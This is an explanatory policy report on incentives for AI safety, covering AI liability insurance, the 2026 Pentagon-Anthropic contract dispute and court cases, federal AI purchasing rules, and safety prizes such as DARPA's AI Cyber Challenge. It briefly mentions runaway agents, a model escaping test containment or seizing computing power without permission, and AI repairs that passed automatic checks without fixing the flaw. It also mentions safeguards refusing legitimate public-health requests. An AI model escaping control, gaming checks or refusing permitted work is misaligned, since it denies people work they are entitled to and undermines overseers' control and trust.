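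The insurers' data were also poor. Many companies never reported attacks, and hackers changed their methods, so past claims were a weak guide to future ones. Insurers had a reason not to investigate attacks closely, because lawyers suing a customer might obtain the findings. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums steeply. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

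Cyber insurers did have some influence. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, and Schwarcz and Wolff agree that some policies required it. But the article gives no figures on losses, and there seems to be no good independent estimate of how much insurers' requirements reduced them. Such an estimate would be hard to make because companies that met strict requirements were probably more careful to begin with, and software makers and regulators were promoting the same safeguard.

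In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham cite cyber insurance as a reason for optimism. It began with tiny policies and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States, and they expect AI insurance to grow the same way. They may be right, but the market's size shows only that companies could buy cover.

### Insurers back away from businesses that use AI

Most businesses that use AI do not have an insurance policy that mentions it. Their insurers may still have to pay for harm caused by an AI system under an old policy for general liability, professional mistakes or cyberattacks, although nobody considered AI when setting the premium. Trout and colleagues call this silent coverage. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering AI cannot encourage its customers to use it safely.

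Insurers have started to remove this exposure. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just because the other side alleged that AI was used. Insurers may go further after the summer's incidents with runaway agents. The company that writes the standard wording confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

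AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. CSIS still warns that insurers could slow American adoption of AI almost as much as strict regulation would. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS report, which recommends a scheme that Fathom developed, so CSIS had some reason to stress the danger. Sharkey and Abraham think such fears will prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

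An exclusion can improve safety in a crude way, because a company that has to pay for its own AI accidents has more reason to prevent them or to avoid using AI where a mistake would be expensive. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect or advise the company. A small business that could not pay a large claim has little more to lose than before, and its victims can no longer collect from the insurer.

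In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map which AI risks insurers will cover. They listed 55 threats, from invented facts to hijacked agents, and 26 insurance items: 14 that offer AI cover, six older types of policy and six kinds of exclusion. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or having no public position, and settled disagreements by discussion.

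Leung and colleagues found that insurers were choosing which AI risks to cover rather than accepting or rejecting them all. Munich Re, for example, concentrates on models whose accuracy declines, while Coalition covers deepfakes and other AI-enabled attacks. The researchers considered only one problem truly new to insurance, the failure of a model that thousands of insured companies rely on at once. Three developers supply more than 80% of business deployments, so even an insurer with customers in many industries could face all their claims in the same week.

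The study relied mainly on marketing material and public filings. If a web page said that a policy covered hallucinations, the coders counted them as covered, whatever the contract said, so Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, had earlier reviewed ordinary corporate policies and found less coverage. Of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type, it marked 90 as excluded and only 13 as fully available.

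### Specialist cover and its safety tests

A few insurers sell policies written for AI, and some of them check the product first. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. The company has to test the model to set that level, so it has better information than most cyber insurers had. Armilla covers errors and invented answers up to $25 million per customer.

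The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in cover. To qualify, customers must meet AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check every quarter that they do. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was named as a customer in February 2026.

This is the clearest example so far of an insurer asking an AI company to pass safety tests, and repeated testing is better than a questionnaire. But there is no public evidence yet that certified companies suffer fewer losses. The first customers may also be the companies that found the standard easiest to meet.

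Trout and colleagues think regular testing could replace the long claims records insurers normally rely on, because AI changes too quickly for old claims to be of much use. They expect cover worth billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and research. AIUC led the work, and the 37 co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, so many of them would benefit from a larger market. They nevertheless acknowledge problems in the current market. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, while only one in five businesses in another claimed to have mature controls over autonomous agents.

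Insurers of ordinary businesses have little direct influence over the labs. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, with exceptions for copyright and other intellectual-property claims. If a faulty model causes a hospital to lose $20 million, the hospital and its insurer will probably bear most of the loss. The insurer could charge less to hospitals that use a safer model, and labs might then compete to make models that qualify for the discount. Insurers would need public model safety ratings that they trusted, like the car ratings based on crash tests that car insurers fund.

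### What frontier labs can buy

OpenAI has obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, according to an October 2025 press report that CSIS cites. Aon, the broker that arranged it, says the insurance industry does not yet have enough capital to insure developers of frontier models.

| Cover or cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| AIUC's maximum cover per customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks | $300 million |
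| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Oregon's claim against OpenAI | $2.035 billion |
| Nuclear industry's pool for one accident | about $16 billion |
| Damage from Hurricane Katrina | about $125 billion |

OpenAI's policy would cover about 15% of what Oregon alone is seeking, and the insurers may not accept the claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims that its social networks were addictive by design. Families make similar claims about chatbots.

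Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement from its own funds. Both labs have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive may save tax and make it easier to buy more cover. But it doesn't add an outsider with money at stake, so a lab that wanted to release a risky model would need approval only from its own subsidiary.

No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier lab change how it trains, tests or releases a model. Insurance contracts are confidential, so it may have happened without becoming public. But a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to delay a release for $300 million of cover. Insurers also struggle to judge the models. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, the broker Gallagher Re complained that insurers could not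 examine it well enough to price the risk.

Some people expect insurers to become more demanding, though so far this is only a forecast. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has founded an institute, partly funded by AIUC, to promote independent audits of frontier labs. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that he thinks pressure for audits could come from insurers, investors and large customers.

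### Compulsory insurance

Weil wants the law to make frontier developers carry liability insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has made a similar proposal, modelled on the insurance required of nuclear plants. Mandatory insurance would help with the judgment-proof problem, in which a lab can't pay for all the harm it causes, since labs have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily.

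Weil proposes compulsory insurance as an alternative to licensed private auditors, which the labs would choose and pay. Connecticut plans to license up to five such auditors from July 2027, and a company that passes an audit will be able to cite it in court. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors. Weil compares the auditors to the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had good reason to be lenient because they competed for the business of the firms whose bonds they rated. An insurer has more reason to be strict, because it has to pay for the damage if it is lenient with a dangerous lab.

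Under his plan, policies would last a year and cover everything the lab does. The premium would depend on the computing power the lab used, the results of safety tests and how widely it released its models. A much larger training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would require a new assessment. Insurers would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, so a lab could save money by making its models easier to test and monitor.

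Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the cyber insurers' mistakes. Assessing a frontier model is at least as hard as assessing a computer network, and if premiums follow company size again, labs will gain nothing by spending more on safety. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they need only a price at which they are willing to sell. That shows insurers could cover AI, but not that their premiums would reward safety, since cyber insurers also found prices they would accept, and those prices mostly had little to do with security. Weil's case is stronger on the number of customers, because an insurer with five very large ones can study each closely, whereas a cyber insurer has thousands.

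Better data would help under either view. CSIS recommends a confidential database for AI accidents and near misses, modelled on an aviation database that receives tens of thousands of reports a year from pilots and air traffic controllers. Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to make companies report harm, rather than wait for insurers to collect the information. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

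The amount of compulsory cover would be difficult to set. If Congress required $300 million, OpenAI would need no more than it reportedly already has. If Congress required $10 billion and insurers would not sell that much, no lab could legally operate until insurers agreed to. Weil accepts this up to a point. He thinks the system is working if a lab has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium.

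Weil accepts that insurance would do little about the most extreme disasters, because the insurer could not pay the damages either. He would therefore make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. He also argues that many precautions reduce the risk of both smaller harms and extreme disasters. Better containment during tests might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and would also make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape.

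### A mutual owned by the labs

Trout prefers to require insurance only for catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. A broad requirement would do less if labs could meet it with little cover or through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. He would bar pure captives, which cover only their owner, and encourage the labs to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like the one for nuclear plants.

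A single insurer would solve the problem of competition, because a lab could not leave for a rival insurer with easier inspections. It would see incidents at every member lab and could warn the others, and it would keep the benefits of research it paid for. As under Friedman's plan, the members would also have a reason to restrain the most reckless among them. Trout thinks they have another reason to cooperate, because one lab's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did.

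But a mutual of five labs cannot spread risk widely. If each member paid in $2 billion, one $10 billion accident would empty the fund. The members could also agree to hold one another to lax standards, particularly if strict ones would delay all their products. Inspectors would learn valuable secrets, so each lab would want them to be independent of its competitors. But independent inspectors would lack some of the expertise that makes INPO's borrowed staff useful. A government that required labs to join could address some of these problems by putting outsiders on the board and giving a regulator access to the inspection reports.

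### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that labs issue such bonds for AI disasters.

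The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the risk is new and uncertain, they would want an extra return of four to six times that loss, so a lab would pay 10 to 14% a year on the money in the fund. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. According to the article, the fund could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

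To reward safety, an independent index would grade each lab, and labs with poor grades would pay a higher rate on their bonds. But the saving from a better grade would hardly affect a frontier lab's plans. If a lab had $100 million of bonds and moving from a bad grade to a good one cut its rate from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year. According to the article itself, frontier labs spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance.

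The event that triggers payment is also hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but could leave victims without money for years. A technical trigger, such as a model gaining access to more than a certain amount of computing power without permission, would be faster but might miss a real disaster or respond to a harmless event. Paying out when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold would avoid arguments about which lab was to blame, but a careless lab would share the cost with careful ones.

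Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock-market crashes. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bonds lost their value, so investors might demand even more interest. The article suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than labs or regulators had assumed. Investors might also stay away only because they had no idea how to judge the risk.

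### A government backstop

The government is the remaining source of money for the largest losses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the cost of future attacks, with total payouts capped at $100 billion a year. CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for AI, but with layers like those in nuclear power, so that insurers and developers lose a great deal of their own money before taxpayers contribute. Trout and colleagues sketch a version in which private insurance pays the first $500 million and an industry pool pays the next tens of billions.

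A backstop can make disasters more likely. If the government pays for the worst losses and charges nothing in advance, labs and insurers have less reason to prevent them, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism scheme has had this effect. A fee based on each lab's risk would help, but somebody would have to estimate that risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests starting with insurers. The federal government already makes them estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost, and it could ask them to do the same for severe AI disasters. The estimates would cover the damage from each disaster, but not its likelihood.

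Congress would also need to define an AI disaster before one happened. When the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug company Merck in 2017, its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded. The dispute over roughly $1.4 billion lasted until January 2024. A failure in a widely used model could produce thousands of such disputes at once, with developers, business customers and their insurers each arguing that somebody else should pay.

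Winning political support for a government backstop may be harder than drafting one. Bessent has promised to refuse any lab that asks the government to take over its liability, and a free backstop would have much the same effect through the insurance market. A backstop that labs paid for, and that covered only losses that exceeded a large industry pool, would be easier to reconcile with his position.

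## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Insurers have had little influence over frontier labs, partly because no law requires labs to buy much insurance. A government that buys AI has more direct influence because it can refuse to pay unless the product meets its terms. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used this power to push AI companies to drop restrictions on how the military could use their models. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, and the government tried to cut off far more of its business than its military contracts.

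### How a large buyer changes a product

A big order can pay for a feature that no private customer would finance alone. Suppose a tamper-proof record of everything an AI agent does would cost $60 million to develop. Banks would like one, but none will commit to buying it in advance. If a government order requiring the record would bring in $80 million before development costs, the company develops it. Offering it to the banks afterwards costs very little, so the company can sell it to them at a price that would not have covered development. The federal airbag order probably helped Ford's other customers in this way.

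The government can also insist on tests. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new version of Claude before the military uses it. Few private customers could afford to investigate a supplier so thoroughly.

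Government requirements affect other customers only if the company sells everyone the same product. Anthropic made a separate version, Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, whereas the safeguard on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Keeping two versions can stop a useful safety feature from spreading to other customers, but in this case it kept the looser military rules from applying to the commercial version.

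Requirements can also spread through contractors. If the Pentagon demands certain rights over AI, a contractor whose software is built on Claude needs to get those rights from Anthropic.

### The two limits

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar awards. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not treated either limit as a security risk.

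That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. This was a claim about the product's safety, and a model's maker probably knows more about its faults than the buyer does. His argument about surveillance was more political. He said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it gives a company no special authority to decide the matter. Anthropic also had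 a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later complained that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions only if officials called for permission in real time. Having to call would be a serious drawback in a war.

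Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

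### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply-chain risk label mainly with foreign sabotage in mind. Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

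Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell Claude to their cloud customers and supply much of the computing power it runs on.

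The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies quickly dropped Claude. A nuclear-security agency told contractors to pause work that used it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws and gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

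Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon ended its existing contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of one of the lawsuits, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says the Pentagon cancelled them. But government lawyers later argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. The judge in that case said this was because her March 26 order had suspended the government's measures.

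### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on August 27. On September 25, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that grew out of a 2010 measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
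| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person", even with good motives |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down, along with the wider bans | Designation upheld |

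The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But the courts also drew different conclusions about the government's motives from many of the same events. Lin emphasised Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The appeals court emphasised that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the government acted only after the company rejected the contract term.

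Lin's reading seems more convincing for the wider bans, since a dispute about military contracts did not require the housing-finance agency to stop using Claude. The appeals court's reading is more plausible for the exclusion it was reviewing, which concerned the Pentagon's own supply chain. The government could have had a real disagreement with Anthropic and also wanted to make an example of it.

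The government planned to appeal Lin's ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's decision would let the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending on November 20.

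For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

The administration is divided over Anthropic. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic", but Michael replied the next day that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

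### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon's best argument was that a model might fail during an operation because its maker disapproved. If Anthropic could cause that, the Pentagon would have good reason to avoid Claude, even if the two limits were sensible.

Anthropic showed that once it hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask. The two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government did not rebut this evidence in Lin's court. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

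The appeals court replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic trains each version and could make the next one refuse more requests. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

This is a fair concern, but every lab can retrain its models. The Pentagon's tests should catch many unwelcome changes before a new version enters service, but they might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. If a version failed the tests, the Pentagon could keep using the old one while it looked for another supplier. That would be a disadvantage if the old model were falling behind, but it is very different from losing a weapon system during a battle.

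The government's behaviour also suggests that it did not greatly fear sabotage. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model, and news reports soon indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

### A safety limit or a supplier's veto?

Anthropic's supporters think the Pentagon is punishing the company for a safety restriction. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its product was not reliable enough for a particular use, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it would not accept the restriction. Companies should be able to give such warnings without risking the rest of their business. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking the label.

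The government's supporters see the dispute as an elected administration refusing to let a supplier set military policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they could a president who used autonomous weapons badly. Another company might also use the same power to forbid something most people would want the military to do.

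The argument about democracy is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. It probably also justifies keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, since Anthropic's terms would apply there too, but it does not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for payroll. Even Lin held that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and if it had done only that, there might have been no lawsuit.

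Other labs will still learn from the punishment. Suppose a lab thinks that insisting on a similar limit carries a 10% chance of being blacklisted, which would cost it $3 billion. The expected cost of the limit is then $300 million, even if the lab has no military revenue to lose. A lab could avoid that cost by never telling the government that its model is unsafe for some purpose, but this would leave soldiers and officials worse informed.

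### What rival labs agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The company relied on existing laws and policies to define those limits, and planned to enforce them by running the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work.

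In a leaked message to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in saying so, though he was right that a limit defined by current law adds little protection if the worry is that the law is out of date.

If OpenAI described its agreement accurately, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more technical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs software that could block a request during an operation, while Anthropic's limits were only contractual. The Pentagon may have objected less to the risk of interruption than to a private company's claim to decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

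### How much money was at stake

The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that the company reported in February 2026. OpenAI's award had the same ceiling but ran for about a year, so it was worth at most 1% of the more than $20 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. In August 2025, both labs offered their products to civilian agencies for a nominal $1, presumably hoping for larger contracts later.

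These figures leave out sales to contractors and intelligence agencies, so total government revenue was higher. Even if the total was five times these figures, losing all of it would have cut Anthropic's revenue by less than 4%. A purchase of that size can pay for a special version of a model, but it is unlikely to determine how a lab trains its main one.

Anthropic could lose much more revenue from its other customers than from the Pentagon. More than 100 businesses contacted the company to ask what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars".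 A loss of $3 billion would be 30 times the most it could earn from the Pentagon agreement in a year.

Anthropic made that estimate while seeking a court order, to describe what might happen without one. The measures were in force for only about four weeks before Lin suspended most of them. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's later claim that the designation had already cost it billions. If so, rapid growth elsewhere hid the loss. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April, and Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart just after the ban. The ban may have attracted some customers who admired Anthropic's refusal, and it probably also introduced Claude to people who had never heard of it.

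Anthropic gave up a small contract and risked a much larger loss to keep the two limits. Its financial incentive was to give in, unless it expected to gain a great deal from customers and employees who approved. The decision is therefore stronger evidence that company leaders' convictions can matter than that government purchasing makes AI safer.

### The rules for civilian agencies

Outside the military, federal purchasing rules include some safety terms. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. Officials can waive these requirements.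 The requirements do not apply to national security systems, so they would not have settled the dispute over Claude.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, sets requirements for agencies' contracts. A vendor may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without consent, a rule that protects privacy. The agency must also be able to monitor the product's performance, which could reveal dangerous faults. Other provisions, such as a preference for American products and measures to make changing suppliers easier, have little to do with safety.

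A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out Trump's order against "woke AI" by requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The truthfulness requirement has some safety value, because a model is safer to rely on when its answers indicate uncertainty, but the neutrality requirement is mainly political. Vendors must also supply an acceptable use policy, technical documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. The large labs already published most of this, so they could meet much of the rule without changing their models.

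In March 2026, a week after the ban on Anthropic, the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause that would extend the Pentagon's approach to civilian purchases. The clause would let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and forbid the system to refuse work because of the vendor's policies. Almost all safeguards occasionally block legitimate requests, so vendors could have trouble keeping them.

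There seems to be no clear public example of a lab making a model safer to satisfy OMB's rules. The best-documented changes for federal customers, including Claude Gov, loosened restrictions. Another such change came after the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble an attempt to make a weapon. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to let the agency use the model. This reasonable exception made Claude more useful to public-health experts without removing the safeguard for everyone else.

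## Prizes for safety: vaccines, software security and alignment

A government buyer can demand a safety feature only if some company knows how to build it. If nobody does, a sponsor can give researchers a grant, which pays for their effort whether or not they succeed. Or it can pay only for a result, through a prize for the best entry, a bounty for each fault reported, or a promise to buy a product once it exists.

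Suppose a safety tool would cost a team $2 million to develop and has a one-in-five chance of working. With a grant, the sponsor pays $2 million and probably gets nothing. With a prize, the team can expect to profit only if the prize exceeds $10 million, which is the cost divided by the chance of success. A $10 million prize would also cost the sponsor $2 million on average, because it would be paid only one time in five. A team that privately knows its idea is hopeless would accept the grant but would not compete for the prize. However, a team competing for the prize has to find $2 million in advance, and every strong rival lowers its chance of winning.

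Without a test that a useless entry would fail, the sponsor may do better to give grants to researchers whose judgement it trusts.

### The vaccine commitment

The best-known promise to buy is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The economist Michael Kremer first proposed the idea in 2000, according to Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to try it.

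Companies that took part had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund paid them another $3.50 for each early dose to help cover the cost of new factories. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the donors' target of 200 million, could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That was enough for the extra payment on its first 64 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million it had to deliver. The fund paid only for vaccines that the World Health Organization had approved and that countries had asked for.

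Pfizer pledged up to 740 million doses through 2025. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies had developed three vaccines, more than 150 million children had received them, and an estimated 700,000 lives had been saved as a result. Dividing the fund by that estimate gives about $2,100 per life, but this leaves out the basic price of the doses and assumes that none of those lives would have been saved without the promise.

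It probably does not deserve all that credit. Pfizer's vaccine and a rival from GSK were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge, and both companies expected to sell mainly to rich countries. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, objected that the fund subsidised two companies that were already earning billions from these vaccines. The promise is more likely to have encouraged the third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, though the Gates Foundation also gave grants for its development.

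The stronger claim is that the promise brought existing vaccines to poor countries sooner. Supporters point to rotavirus vaccines, which came out around the same time without a similar fund and spread more slowly. But a comparison of two vaccines can't rule out other causes, such as different supply problems. Kremer was also assessing his own idea. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the paper, calls for further checks on its estimates.

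### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. It offered $29.5 million in prizes (DARPA, 2024). Success is fairly easy to test, because the organisers can plant flaws and check whether the systems find and repair them.

DARPA also reduced the risk of entering by combining the prize with something close to a grant. Each of the seven finalists, chosen from 42 teams, won $2 million in the semifinal. For the final, each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits.

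In the final, the seven systems worked alone for about 143 hours on real programs containing 63 planted flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review written partly by members of competing institutions, describes the scoring. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a repair. Last-minute answers earned half as much as immediate ones. Systems also earned points for correctly judging whether a security alert was genuine and for correctly matching flaws to repairs. Inaccurate answers reduced the total, slightly at first and then more steeply. Theori, a security company, lost 16.3 points this way and finished third instead of second, which cost it $1.5 million.

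Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These were 86% and 68% of the planted flaws, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote repairs for 11 such flaws.

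DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, including a single judgement about an alert. The finalists spent $359,000 on computing in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired, not counting salaries and prize money.

Some repairs passed the automatic checks but were wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents and had people review the repairs that passed. The reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's repairs and 46% of the other's. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. About four-fifths of the repairs from each of the top two teams were accurate, but fewer than a third of those from two other finalists were.

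To accept the prizes, teams had to publish their systems for anyone to use. DARPA then offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used them on important software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid them $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reports less progress with the companies that run critical infrastructure, many of which are slow to adopt new technology or to give permission. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Trail of Bits, which placed second, has had more success with the federal health department on medical devices.

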